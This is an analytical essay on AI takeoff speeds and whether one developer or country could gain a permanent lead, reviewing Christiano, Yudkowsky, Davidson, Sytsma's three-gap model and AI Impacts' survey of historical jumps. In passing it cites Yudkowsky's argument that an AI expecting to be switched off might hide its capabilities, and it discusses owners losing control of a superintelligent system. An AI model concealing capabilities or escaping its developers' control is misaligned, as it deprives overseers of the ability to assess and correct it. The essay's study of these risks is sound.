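In Bostrom's account, the leading AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. In the discussion of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano noted that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became a thousand times as productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and that even a ten-thousandfold gain would give it only a modest fraction of world output. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. Without a rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

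Frontier developers now start from a larger base. By the same rough calculation, a company with Anthropic's revenue of more than $65 billion a year would need about a thousandfold gain to match half of world output. That is a smaller jump than a billion-dollar team would have needed, but the company's customers and government would also be watching it much more closely than anyone watched such a team.

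A later philosophy paper, *The polarity problem*, examines how likely it is that a single system ends up in control, given that at least one power-seeking AGI exists. Its natural first answer, which has the same structure as Bostrom's argument, is that the first such system can stop the others from ever gaining as much power if it gains power quickly relative to how far behind the others are.

### Christiano's test

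Christiano became the main defender of a gradual takeoff with his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He concluded that someone will build a slightly worse AGI first, and that it would already transform the world. Yudkowsky answered the essay in a long online exchange in 2021.

To make the disagreement testable, Christiano predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years takes 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. He therefore expects several years of growth at roughly 19% before growth reaches 100%.

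The four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise, any growing economy that doubled in one year would pass the test, because it would also have at least doubled over the four years ending on the same day.

Christiano called this outcome "slow takeoff", but he expected the economy to go from unprecedented growth to much faster growth within years. He was the leading gradualist, yet he wasn't certain of this forecast and thought a break in the trend was quite likely compared with most catastrophes. Alexander reports that he gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three. Elsewhere Christiano put the chance of a one-year doubling without an earlier four-year doubling at about 30%, and the chance of the more extreme world that Yudkowsky describes at perhaps 10 to 20%.

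Yudkowsky rejected economic output as a measure of AI progress. Regulators can delay the use of a capable AI, as they can with self-driving cars, so it could exist for years without affecting output much. People could still lose control of a far more capable AI that no regulator had approved. An AI that expected people to switch it off might also hide what it could do. He expects output to stay near its trend until very close to the end.

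His objection has support from a writer with a different picture of the technology. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into an AI-driven part and everything else, and argues that AI could develop gradually while barely affecting total output until late. Suppose the AI part starts at 1% of output and steadily doubles every three months, while the rest grows 3% a year. Output rises by 18% in the first year and triples in the second, with no four-year doubling beforehand. If the AI part doubled once a year instead, the four-year doubling would come first. Christiano's test can therefore indicate a fast takeoff when there was no jump in the technology, so it is not enough on its own for judging competition between developers.

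Christiano replied that he was happy to use other measures, such as jobs, money or benchmark scores, and would predict gradual progress in those too. Alexander explains why this didn't satisfy Yudkowsky with the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark, but the year it goes from 66 to 200, everything changes. Afterwards the curve looks smooth to anyone who knows which quantity to plot, but people living through it would not have known where on the curve the danger lay. The argument is sound within its limits, and it means that a smooth capability index, such as the one gradualists cite, can't rule out a sudden change in what AI systems can do.

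### From apes to humans

Yudkowsky's favourite precedent for a jump is human evolution. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* gives the standard version, in which ancestors no more capable than chimpanzees developed, in a geologically short time, into a species with language, art and science that came to dominate the world.

By Alexander's rough numbers, the human line has been separate from the chimpanzee's for about seven million of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same proportion of the history of AI, counted from 1955, is about one year. Brain size alone doesn't explain the change in ability, because the steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to nuclear weapons. If AI developed like this, a chimpanzee-level system would have little economic use, and a human-level system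 would follow within a year.

Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, and skill with technology hardly helped with that. Simple changes that would have made them much better at science could therefore go unused for millions of years. AI developers do reward usefulness, so they should find such changes early, while the rest of the system is still weak. Alexander compares the chimpanzee to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to hire salespeople. Hiring them would sharply increase its sales, but few companies that care about profit would take long to do so.

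Yudkowsky answered that evolution had not selected humans for science either. It selected them for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, yet the same brains can build nuclear power stations. So for at least one kind of mind, a modest change opens up a huge range of skills.

That much follows from the history, because it happened once. But the history doesn't show that developers will reach such a place as late and as suddenly as evolution did, which a break in the trend requires. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* set out to criticise Christiano's reply, but it reports only a slight shift in view towards a very fast takeoff during the writing.

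Events since 2021 have mostly favoured Christiano on this argument. An artificial chimpanzee would have had no customers, but AI systems much less general than people have earned their makers tens of billions of dollars. Much of the visible difference between people and chimpanzees also comes from culture that people accumulated over tens of thousands of years, after their brains had reached roughly their modern size. Language models skip that slow accumulation because they absorb a large part of the culture from their training text. Any future jump like the human one would have to come from something these models lack.

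### A missing ingredient

General intelligence may need several parts to work together, so that a system missing just one gets little benefit from the rest. Yudkowsky compares this to powered flight, where the Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that flew rather than enlarging one that flew badly. He adds that nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. If AGI is like this, the nearest competitor could have almost the same technology but only a tiny fraction of the results.

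Christiano thinks this pattern is rare. Most technologies combine many innovations, and a version without some of them usually still works to a degree. He accepts nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He attributes other jumps to a lack of interest. He thinks DeepMind's AlphaGo, for example, passed earlier Go programs so abruptly because few people had put much money into Go. With hundreds of billions of dollars going into AI, he expects competitors to fill in the intermediate steps. How often large jumps occur is a historical question that a few favourite inventions on each side cannot settle. Alexander calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis", because each side can keep answering the other's analogies with more of its own.

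Yudkowsky's more precise example is a nuclear pile, where each neutron releases some average number of new ones. If that number is 0.999, one neutron leads to about a thousand in total before the reaction dies out, but if it is 1.001, the reaction grows. He used the example against Christiano's claim that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky said this may be true, but the mediocre AI might come only a month earlier.

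The example shows that a tiny change in a design can separate a process that stops from one that keeps growing, but not that the growth will be fast. If each generation of neutrons is 1.001 times as large as the last, their number takes about 700 generations to double. Some neutrons emerge late, which stretches the average generation in such a pile to about a tenth of a second, so the doubling takes about a minute. If each round of AI improvement took a month, 700 rounds would take nearly 60 years. Growth in Yudkowsky's example is fast because neutron generations are short. Whether AI research could grow as quickly depends on how long each round takes and how much improvement it brings.

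Alexander doubts the comparison for another reason. A pile loses neutrons, but he sees nothing in AI research that corresponds to this loss, so an AI that can keep improving itself at all is already above the threshold. He prefers to think of research as work that people and machines share, with the human share shrinking gradually. An AI could do two-thirds of AI research without being able to do all of it, just as interns in some laboratories do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for a few problems. Christiano adds that machines should overtake people at research when they are about as fast as people, and he estimated that AI's impact would then double in around a year rather than weeks.

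That reply is persuasive if the last few problems are like the others. But if the professor's part is the one that machines cannot yet do, removing the need for the professor might free a lot of labour at once, because the interns would no longer have to wait for one person.

If the missing ingredient is a single idea, it would also be hard to keep secret, because a departing employee could explain it in an afternoon. Rivals reproduced reasoning models within months of seeing them. The discovery would give a company a lasting lead only if it could complete most of a takeoff before rivals learned the idea, so this argument depends on a short takeoff as well as a jump.

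### Unused hardware and knowledge

Bostrom's other reason for expecting low recalcitrance is an overhang, a stock of existing resources that a new method can exploit immediately. If the first human-level program runs on modest hardware, its owner can buy a thousand times as much and run a thousand copies. Or a system might learn to read with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at the speed of a machine. Bostrom imagines it mastering the Library of Congress within a few weeks and then knowing more than any person.

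Grace asked why such a system would not have already read most of the internet while learning to read that well. If extra hardware helps and is cheap, developers should also have bought it earlier. Both gains would be huge for an AI that appeared fully formed at human level, but she thought any realistic project would make them gradually during development. Each can also happen only once. A participant in the same discussion suggested that a system below some threshold might be unable to use the resources, but conceded that this assumes another jump that needs explaining.

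Christiano makes a similar reply about scale. He argues that before one developer trains a very powerful system, another will have trained a slightly worse one with somewhat less money, because that system would already be worth having.

Developers went on to do what Grace's objection describes. They trained their models on enormous quantities of text long before the models reasoned well, and they have spent heavily on hardware at every stage. Bostrom's example of the ten-year-old in the library is therefore a poor guide to any system that might now appear.

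Two stocks remain, though. One is the chips that serve customers, which a company with a much better automated researcher could move to research the same day. The other is the record of work that models have already done. A method that let models learn from experience could use the whole record at once, and the companies with the most users would have the largest records. Neither stock existed on this scale when Bostrom wrote. But several developers hold large amounts of both, so an overhang would put one of them far ahead only if the new method stayed secret for a while.

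### Fast without a jump

Yudkowsky and Christiano found it hard to agree on a prediction that would separate their views. Both expected progress to look steady for the next few years, and Yudkowsky thought it could look steady until the end. They eventually found that they disagreed about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Yudkowsky thought somewhat more likely to happen soon than Christiano did. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 olympiad. This slightly favours Yudkowsky's view on speed, but it favours the gradualists' view on competition, because the two rivals announced their results within days of each other.

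They disagree about jumps but agree on much else. Christiano also expects AI to speed up AI research, perhaps doubling the pace of the whole field, then doubling it again six months later and again three months after that. If so, a follower that stays a fixed time behind the leader falls further and further behind in capability.

*Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a forecast that is very fast but has no sudden jump. Tom Davidson, who built the model behind it, predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman systems within another year. If progress were even over the three years, a follower four months behind would be able to do about 91% of jobs when the leader could do 100%, and many customers would hardly notice the difference. But after that, a four-month lead would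 be at least a third of the time between human-level and significantly superhuman AI, and the leader would no longer be slowed by work that only humans could do.

The leading company may not be the one that gains. Any company that finds a missing ingredient becomes the leader, even if it was behind the day before, and the owner of a superintelligent system may not control it. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, argues that it doesn't matter who wins the race, because an AI doesn't acquire the preferences of whoever is closest to it. If that is right, a company with a four-month lead would be the first to lose control of its system.

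## The case that a lead can become permanent without a jump

A leader may not need a sudden advance to leave its rivals behind for good. If being ahead brings in money, data and computing power that the leader can use to extend its lead, gradual competition could still end with one winner. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, named this outcome in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026). He uses the term for a situation in which economic feedback keeps widening a lead until the follower cannot restore the balance. His model builds on two less formal arguments, one about secret ideas and one about economic growth.

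### Secret ideas

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in 2019 that even a gradual takeoff could give one project a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. He started from a forecast he had heard from Christiano, that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He estimated that a great power of the industrial era would have needed a lead of about 30 years to conquer everyone else. One warship of a new type could defeat whole fleets of the type it replaced, and a fighter plane could shoot down planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast, he reasoned, a lead of between four months and three years would give the same advantage.

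No country ever got 30 years ahead. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. Kokotajlo thought an AI project could protect its secrets better, because it is much smaller than an economy and would have to keep them for only a few years. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States.

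Kokotajlo imagined many projects, each able to use all public ideas plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secret ideas has the most to work with, so it finds new ones fastest. Its lead can therefore grow even if the rest of the world, taken together, finds far more ideas. He put the chance that one project or AI system would be able to take over the world in this kind of future at 30% or more.

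Within months, Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong because he had treated a lead measured in ideas as if it were a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 30 secret ideas and the world finds ten ideas a year, which puts the leader three years ahead. If the world speeds up to 100 ideas a year and the leader's stock stays the same, the leader is less than four months ahead, and it would need 300 secret ideas to be three years ahead again. The lead in time shrinks as progress accelerates, unless the leader makes a large part of that progress itself.

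One of his readers asked whether a project's power might come from its lead in ideas, and Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". If 30 secret ideas are enough to win, the leader still has all 30 after the world speeds up, although it has only a few months to use them. He also still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get far enough ahead. So the corrected argument depends on how much of the world's progress happens inside the leading project. If a company's own AI systems did most of the research, public ideas would be of little help to it or its rivals.

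### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers a country that becomes dominant through economic growth alone. Two countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size, but Davidson expects growth to accelerate once AI and robots can do all work, because a country can then turn output into more labour, which produces more output. He notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

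In his simplest version, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output:

output = starting output ÷ (1 − k × starting output × years)

The constant k sets the speed of growth. Suppose one country starts at 60 and another at 40. When the larger one has grown tenfold, to 600, the smaller one has only reached 100. When the larger one reaches 6,000, the smaller one is at about 118. The ratio between them has risen from 1.5 to 6 and then to 51, though both countries followed the same smooth equation.

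Trade weakens this argument. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc must produce more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else, and he thinks the leader in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and by his estimate a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

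No country can make everything it needs, however. The supply chain for advanced chips spans many countries, and a leader that stopped trading would have to reinvent essential parts of it. Davidson thinks the leader might accept even a temporary threefold fall in output if growth were fast enough to make up the loss soon. It could also reduce its trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

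Davidson is less sure that a leader could keep others from copying its technology. OpenAI made reasoning models easier to reproduce just by announcing o1 and publishing a graph of how its performance rose with computing power. Rivals can also take robots and chips apart to see how they work. AI companies in the leading country would want to sell abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. For example, American AI systems might teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, which would leave the robots in Germany. Davidson therefore thinks a leader could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A bloc of democracies might make that effort against authoritarian countries, or a small group might after seizing power.

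In the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo objected that people copy at human speed. If the leader's technology advances at 100 times the normal pace, foreign engineers who need months to understand a product will be copying something obsolete. Davidson replied that followers with capable AI of their own could copy faster too. Kokotajlo answered that AI six months behind the leader's would be far too slow in a world like that of *AI 2027*. Davidson largely agreed about such a world, where he guessed that a six-month lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. But he expected followers to get almost equally good AI once software progress levelled off, and they might still have years of industrial growth in which to catch up.

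Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagree mostly about how quickly robots and factories could multiply. Kokotajlo's reply also moves away from gradual competition, because it relies on an intelligence explosion to make copying too slow. If progress is slower, Davidson's doubt about copying remains strong.

Even a country that had outgrown the rest of the world might not stay ahead, because technology may eventually reach its limits and followers could then catch up. Davidson suggests that a leader could make its position permanent by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. He leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of those resources.

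A company would find this harder than a country. It would need to gain a monopoly on frontier AI and, before losing it, acquire more than half of the world's physical capital, which Davidson puts at about $400 trillion. If the company started with $1 trillion of machines that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But Davidson estimates that physical capital would double about once a year after AGI, and at that rate the company would have less than $2 trillion after nine months. He calls the scenario unlikely but surprisingly plausible. In a later note, he judged it somewhat more likely because the company might start with the much better AI that exists after a software intelligence explosion.

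### Three gaps

Sytsma's model can be used to calculate how fast technology must spread to stop a lead from growing, which Davidson does not do. It tracks three gaps between two economies, a leader and a follower. The technology gap (T) is the difference in how productive their methods are, including their AI. The deployment gap (D) is the difference in how much work they have AI do, and the hardware gap (H) is the difference in their capacity to run it. All three are logarithms, so a gap of 0 means the two are level, 0.5 means the leader is about 65% ahead, and 4.6 means it is ahead a hundredfold.

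After any initial head start has faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

change in T = t × T + learning × D

change in D = d × D + uptake × T − bottleneck × (D − H)

change in H = h × H + reinvestment × Y

The small letters t, d and h describe how each gap affects its own growth. A negative value means the gap fades as the follower catches up by copying and investing. At t = −0.14, for example, half of the technology gap would disappear in five years if nothing else affected it. A positive t means better technology helps the leader improve faster than the follower, so a wider gap tends to grow faster. The value of t doesn't measure how much research speeds up inside either economy.

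The other terms connect the gaps. An economy that uses AI widely gains data and experience, which improve its technology (learning). Better technology leads people to use more AI (uptake). Y is the gap in income per person, and a richer economy can build more data centres and chip factories (reinvestment).

The bottleneck applies only when the leader's advantage in deployment is larger than its advantage in hardware, because the extra AI then has nothing to run on. Sytsma says that hardware "binds" in this case, and he replaces D with H in the first equation because the leader can learn only from systems it runs.

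Income depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. If investors respond quickly to higher productivity, the income gap is the technology gap plus the deployment gap (T + D), or the technology gap plus the hardware gap (T + H) when hardware limits deployment. If they respond slowly, the income gap takes longer to open. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment cannot stop a lead that would otherwise grow.

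### When a lead fades

As long as hardware is plentiful, only the equations for technology and deployment matter. A lead fades if it meets both of these conditions:

t + d < 0

t × d > learning × uptake

The first condition means that, on balance, the two gaps shrink on their own. The second compares that shrinking with a loop in which better technology increases deployment and wider deployment improves technology. If the loop is stronger, even a tiny lead grows. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel. The lead can grow while t is negative, which means that technology is continually spreading to the follower.

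He illustrates the model with several hypothetical futures. A "scaling wall" is a world in which AI progress gets stuck and leads fade fast. The "development flywheel" case has equally ordinary technology but very strong learning and uptake, and the "stable gap" case is meant to show a lead that lasts without exploding. All three meet the first condition, because both t and d are negative, but they differ on the second:

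| Case | t and d | t × d | Learning × uptake | If hardware is plentiful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 each | 0.0625 | 0.005 | Lead fades |
| Development flywheel | −0.20 each | 0.04 | 0.81 | Lead grows |
| Stable gap | −0.15 each | 0.0225 | 0.08 | Lead grows |

The stable gap is therefore not stable when hardware is plentiful. Its gaps would double about every five years. They stay bounded because the leader's deployment soon outruns its hardware, and a different condition then decides the outcome. With fast investment, the main requirement is

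t × (h + reinvestment) > learning × reinvestment

In the stable gap case, h is −0.15, reinvestment is 0.05 and learning is 0.2. The left side is 0.015 and the right side is 0.010, so the lead shrinks, but only by about 2% a year. At that rate it would take more than 30 years to halve, which is why it looks almost constant over the 20 years Sytsma simulates. If reinvestment rose to 0.065, the lead would grow instead.

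The same hardware limit applies to the flywheel case, where it makes the gaps double about every four and a half years instead of every year. The leader still pulls away, mainly because it spends its extra income on hardware and learns from running more AI. Scarce hardware slows the leader, but it can also protect the lead if the leader can afford to expand faster than the follower. Sytsma calls this the hardware moat.

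### The simulations

Nobody has measured learning or uptake for AGI, so Sytsma drew the values at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. Learning and uptake each ranged from 0 to 1, and t ranged from −0.30 to 0.50. The reinvestment range corresponds to spending 0.3% to 10% of GDP on AI infrastructure. The leader also got a random head start of three to 24 months.

| Head start | Converged, fast investment | Converged, slow investment | 100-fold gap, fast investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
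|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

Between 20% and 24% of runs converged, meaning that the two economies tended back towards equality. The length of the head start made almost no difference. In equations like these, the size of a lead doesn't affect whether it grows or fades. A longer head start only makes a growing lead reach a given size sooner.

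The last two columns show the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, about half of all runs. If the two start with equal incomes, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to open that gap. A separate growth model from RAND suggests that adopting AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to growth. An advantage of that size would make the leader about twice as rich as the follower after 20 years.

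The remaining 28% of runs diverged without reaching the 100-fold mark, and after 20 years the leader in these runs was only about 30% richer on average. An income gap that small is hardly dominance, so it would be misleading to add these runs to the others and report that nearly 80% ended with a decisive advantage.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive t, meaning that technology reinforced itself. Another 80 reached it through the hardware moat and two through the development flywheel. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median time of about ten years for the runs with self-reinforcing technology, though some took only three, and about 14.5 years for the others.

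Sytsma attributes the rarity of pure flywheels to the narrow conditions they need, but on his ranges the flywheel condition itself holds in about 86% of draws in which t is negative. Pure flywheels are rare because hardware seldom stays plentiful while deployment grows. If hardware were never scarce, only about 5% of all runs would converge, instead of 21%. In this model, limited hardware therefore prevents many more runaway leads than the spread of technology does by itself.

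Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. In "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's technical progress and restricts its hardware, for example with export controls on chips. The strong version prevented a 100-fold gap in 11.5% of the runs with self-reinforcing technology and in 92.8% of the others. In "ecosystem containment", the follower tries to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The strong version of this prevented the gap in only 0.8% and 19.3% of runs, respectively. Acting earlier helped, but early, strong denial still worked only about a quarter of the time against self-reinforcing technology.

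These results depend on how large Sytsma made the interventions. Strong denial lowers t by 0.06, while t can be as high as 0.50, so it can turn self-reinforcement into ordinary fading only when t starts between 0 and 0.06, the lowest 12% of its positive range. A policy that lowered t by 0.30 would look much better. The 92.8% figure also comes from just over 80 runs.

### Why the shares are not probabilities

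Sytsma sampled t evenly between −0.30 and 0.50. 62.5% of that range is above zero, and every run with a positive t diverges, so at most 37.5% of the runs could have converged, whatever the other parameters were. The choice of range also largely explains why 96% of the 100-fold gaps involve self-reinforcing technology.

It is more informative to separate the two groups. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive t, and 1,942 of these, or roughly 78%, reached a 100-fold gap. Of the 1,500 or so with a negative t, 82 did, which is about 5.5%. Anyone who has a view on how likely self-reinforcing technology is can combine these rates:

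| Chance that t is positive | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap | Share of these with self-reinforcing technology |
|---|---|---|
| 62.5% (Sytsma's range) | 51% | 96% |
| 25% | 24% | 83% |
| 10% | 13% | 61% |

These figures still use Sytsma's other ranges, including those for learning and uptake, which he says have no empirical precedent. He presents the simulations as a way to explore mechanisms, not as forecasts. But the shorter article cites the 40% to 60% of runs that reached a 100-fold gap as evidence that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions". The percentages can't support that claim because they depend heavily on how often he assumed a positive t.

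The top of the range is questionable too. Sytsma starts from software that doubles in quality every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year in logarithms. He supposes that automated research makes this four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for technology in general, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a gap between the two economies. This gives

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

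which he rounds to 0.5. The calculation describes a technology gap that widens by a fixed 0.5 each year. In his equations, though, t multiplies the existing gap, so the gap widens faster as it grows. If the leader starts 28% ahead, the two versions are not far apart after five years, when its technology is about 16 times as good as the follower's in one and 21 times in the other. After ten years the fixed version gives about 190 times and the multiplying version about 10^16 times. The estimate therefore supports a fast-growing lead but not the explosive feedback that the upper part of the range produces.

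The equations also assume that a follower doesn't catch up any faster when it is further behind. This favours the leader, because a larger gap leaves more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges that relaxing the assumption could replace a gap that grows forever with one that is very large but finite. A follower might still be unable to recover from such a gap, but its size would depend on how copying works, which the simulations don't cover.

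### If AI cannot replace every worker

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace people in every kind of work, so a country never runs short of labour as long as it can run more AI. This is a stronger assumption than AGI that does all cognitive work, because it also covers physical work such as laying cables and repairing machines. In an appendix, he relaxes the assumption and concludes that a decisive economic advantage would still be possible.

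That conclusion depends on how badly AI and people need each other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. When it is above one, more of one kind of labour can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below one, the scarcer kind becomes a bottleneck. The table shows how much total effective labour rises in Sytsma's formula when a country doubles its AI labour:

| Elasticity of substitution | AI labour equals human labour | AI labour is 99 times human labour |
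|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 50% | 99% |
| 2 | 46% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.5% |

With an elasticity of 2, the results are close to those for perfect substitutes, and Sytsma's conclusion holds up well. With an elasticity of 0.5, a country that already has plenty of AI gains almost nothing from adding more, because AI needs people to complement it. A lead in deployment would then stop producing a lead in income, and the leader would lose much of the money that funds its hardware moat. Sytsma states that extra deployment matters more as AI becomes dominant, but this is true only when the elasticity is above 1. A leader could still pull ahead through better technology, which in his model also makes human workers more productive.

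### From countries to companies

Sytsma models two economies with no allies or other competitors, and he assumes that both keep control of their AI. The model is about countries, but the contest between AI developers has similar feedback loops. A company with better models wins more customers, learns from what they do and spends the revenue on chips.

A country has to build most of its infrastructure out of what it produces, but an AI company can also buy hardware with money from investors who expect it to earn more later. That helps a follower as long as investors believe it can catch up.

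If investors lost confidence in the followers, the same link could favour the leader more strongly than in any of Sytsma's simulations. Suppose a lead in hardware fades by 15% a year, as in the stable gap case. Once reinvestment exceeds 0.15, the condition for a fading lead cannot hold, however quickly technology spreads. His range for countries stops at 0.10, but a company that attracted most of the industry's capital might well exceed that.

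## Does AI progress come in jumps?

Money from investors and customers can widen an existing lead, but a sudden jump in progress would create a new one and could put a company years ahead of rivals that were level with it a month before. Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the likelihood of such a jump mostly by trading examples, while Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts tried to count jumps.

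### How to measure a jump

Their survey, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which they last revised substantially in 2020, measures each jump in years of earlier progress:

size of jump = (progress since the last record ÷ earlier progress per year) − years since the last record

Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. Since it took only five, the jump is 95 years. The survey counts jumps of ten years or more and calls those of at least 100 years "large".

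In its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts usually extends a straight line or an exponential, and accepts that a faster trend has begun only after two surprising records in a row. It calls a jump robust if the jump clearly departs from a well-established trend.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a case where this choice greatly changes the size of the jump. The Great Eastern, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ship sizes were growing exponentially, it came about 400 years early. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing along a hyperbola, a curve that steepens until it reaches infinity at a fixed date, in this case the late 1860s. On that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. A software intelligence explosion in which each doubling takes 76% as long as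 the last follows the same kind of curve, so someone who expects such an explosion may see no jump where others see an enormous one.

### Ten events in 38 trends

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of ten years or more, but most of them came from sparse or irregular data. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events caused all of those:

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
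|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| Great Eastern, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
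| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large, robust jump. Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. The figure is at best an upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends they expected to contain jumps.

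This is hard to turn into a probability for AI. An average trend had one large, robust jump per thousand years, while 1.4% of all new data points were such jumps. Seventeen models took the lead on Epoch's index in the 27 months to June 2026. The rate per year gives a 0.2% chance of a large jump in that time, and the rate per data point gives about 21% (1 − 0.986^17). Nobody has a good reason to prefer either rate for a field that sets records every few weeks.

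The survey's scale is also too coarse to capture some jumps that would matter in competition between AI developers. When followers are about four months behind, a jump worth two years of progress would be six times the usual lag, but AI Impacts would not have counted it.

Its findings about where jumps occur are more useful. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for other trends. Some jumps also came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Planes had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By 1919 planes were far faster than ships, so the first non-stop crossing was about four times as fast as the best liner. Grace notes that someone tracking rocket speeds could also have predicted the missile's jump. Because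 research requires several skills at once, an AI system that can do it alone might also arrive suddenly, even if each skill improves smoothly.

### Nuclear explosives and chess programs

Nuclear weapons caused the largest jump among the ten events. A standard measure of an explosive is its strength relative to the same weight of TNT. By Grace's figures, the best explosives went from about half as strong as TNT to about twice as strong over roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. At the old rate of two doublings per thousand years, the roughly 11 doublings from 2 to 4,500 would have taken some 5,600 years on these rounded figures. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates about 7,000 years from the detailed data, and more than 3,000 with other ways of drawing the trend.

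The first atomic bombs were not clearly an advance in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 prices, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. Once the factories existed, an additional bomb of the 1946 type cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. Including the cost of the Manhattan Project, the average was about $111,000 per ton. AI Impacts considers this evidence weak, partly because the TNT price covers only the explosive, not the rest of the bomb. Even so, somebody who tracked only cost would probably have seen nothing unusual in 1945, although one aircraft could now destroy a city. Prices for routine AI work could likewise fall smoothly while one developer built a system that no number of older systems could replace.

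Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, suggests that the jump in explosive power came from the energy gap between chemical and nuclear reactions. Nuclear reactions release roughly a hundred thousand times as much energy by weight as chemical ones, and almost nothing lies in between. The chain reaction doesn't seem to explain the size of the jump. This weakens Yudkowsky's comparison of AI with a nuclear pile, because AI research could have a threshold like the pile's without a similarly large gain from crossing it.

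Chess programs improved smoothly, with one notable jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the rating of the best program from 1984 to 2018, using the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings, which are based on games between programs. The top rating rose in nearly a straight line, except for a jump in 2008 equal to about four years of progress. Part of that jump came from a change in measurement, because the association moved some programs to much faster computers at the same time as a strong new program, Rybka 3, took the lead. Some of the improvement was real, since Rybka 3 also caused a large rise on lists that had kept their old hardware.

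IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, in the middle of this smooth period. Chess programs on ordinary computers were improving at about the same rate before and after the match, although it seemed to the public that computers had suddenly overtaken people.

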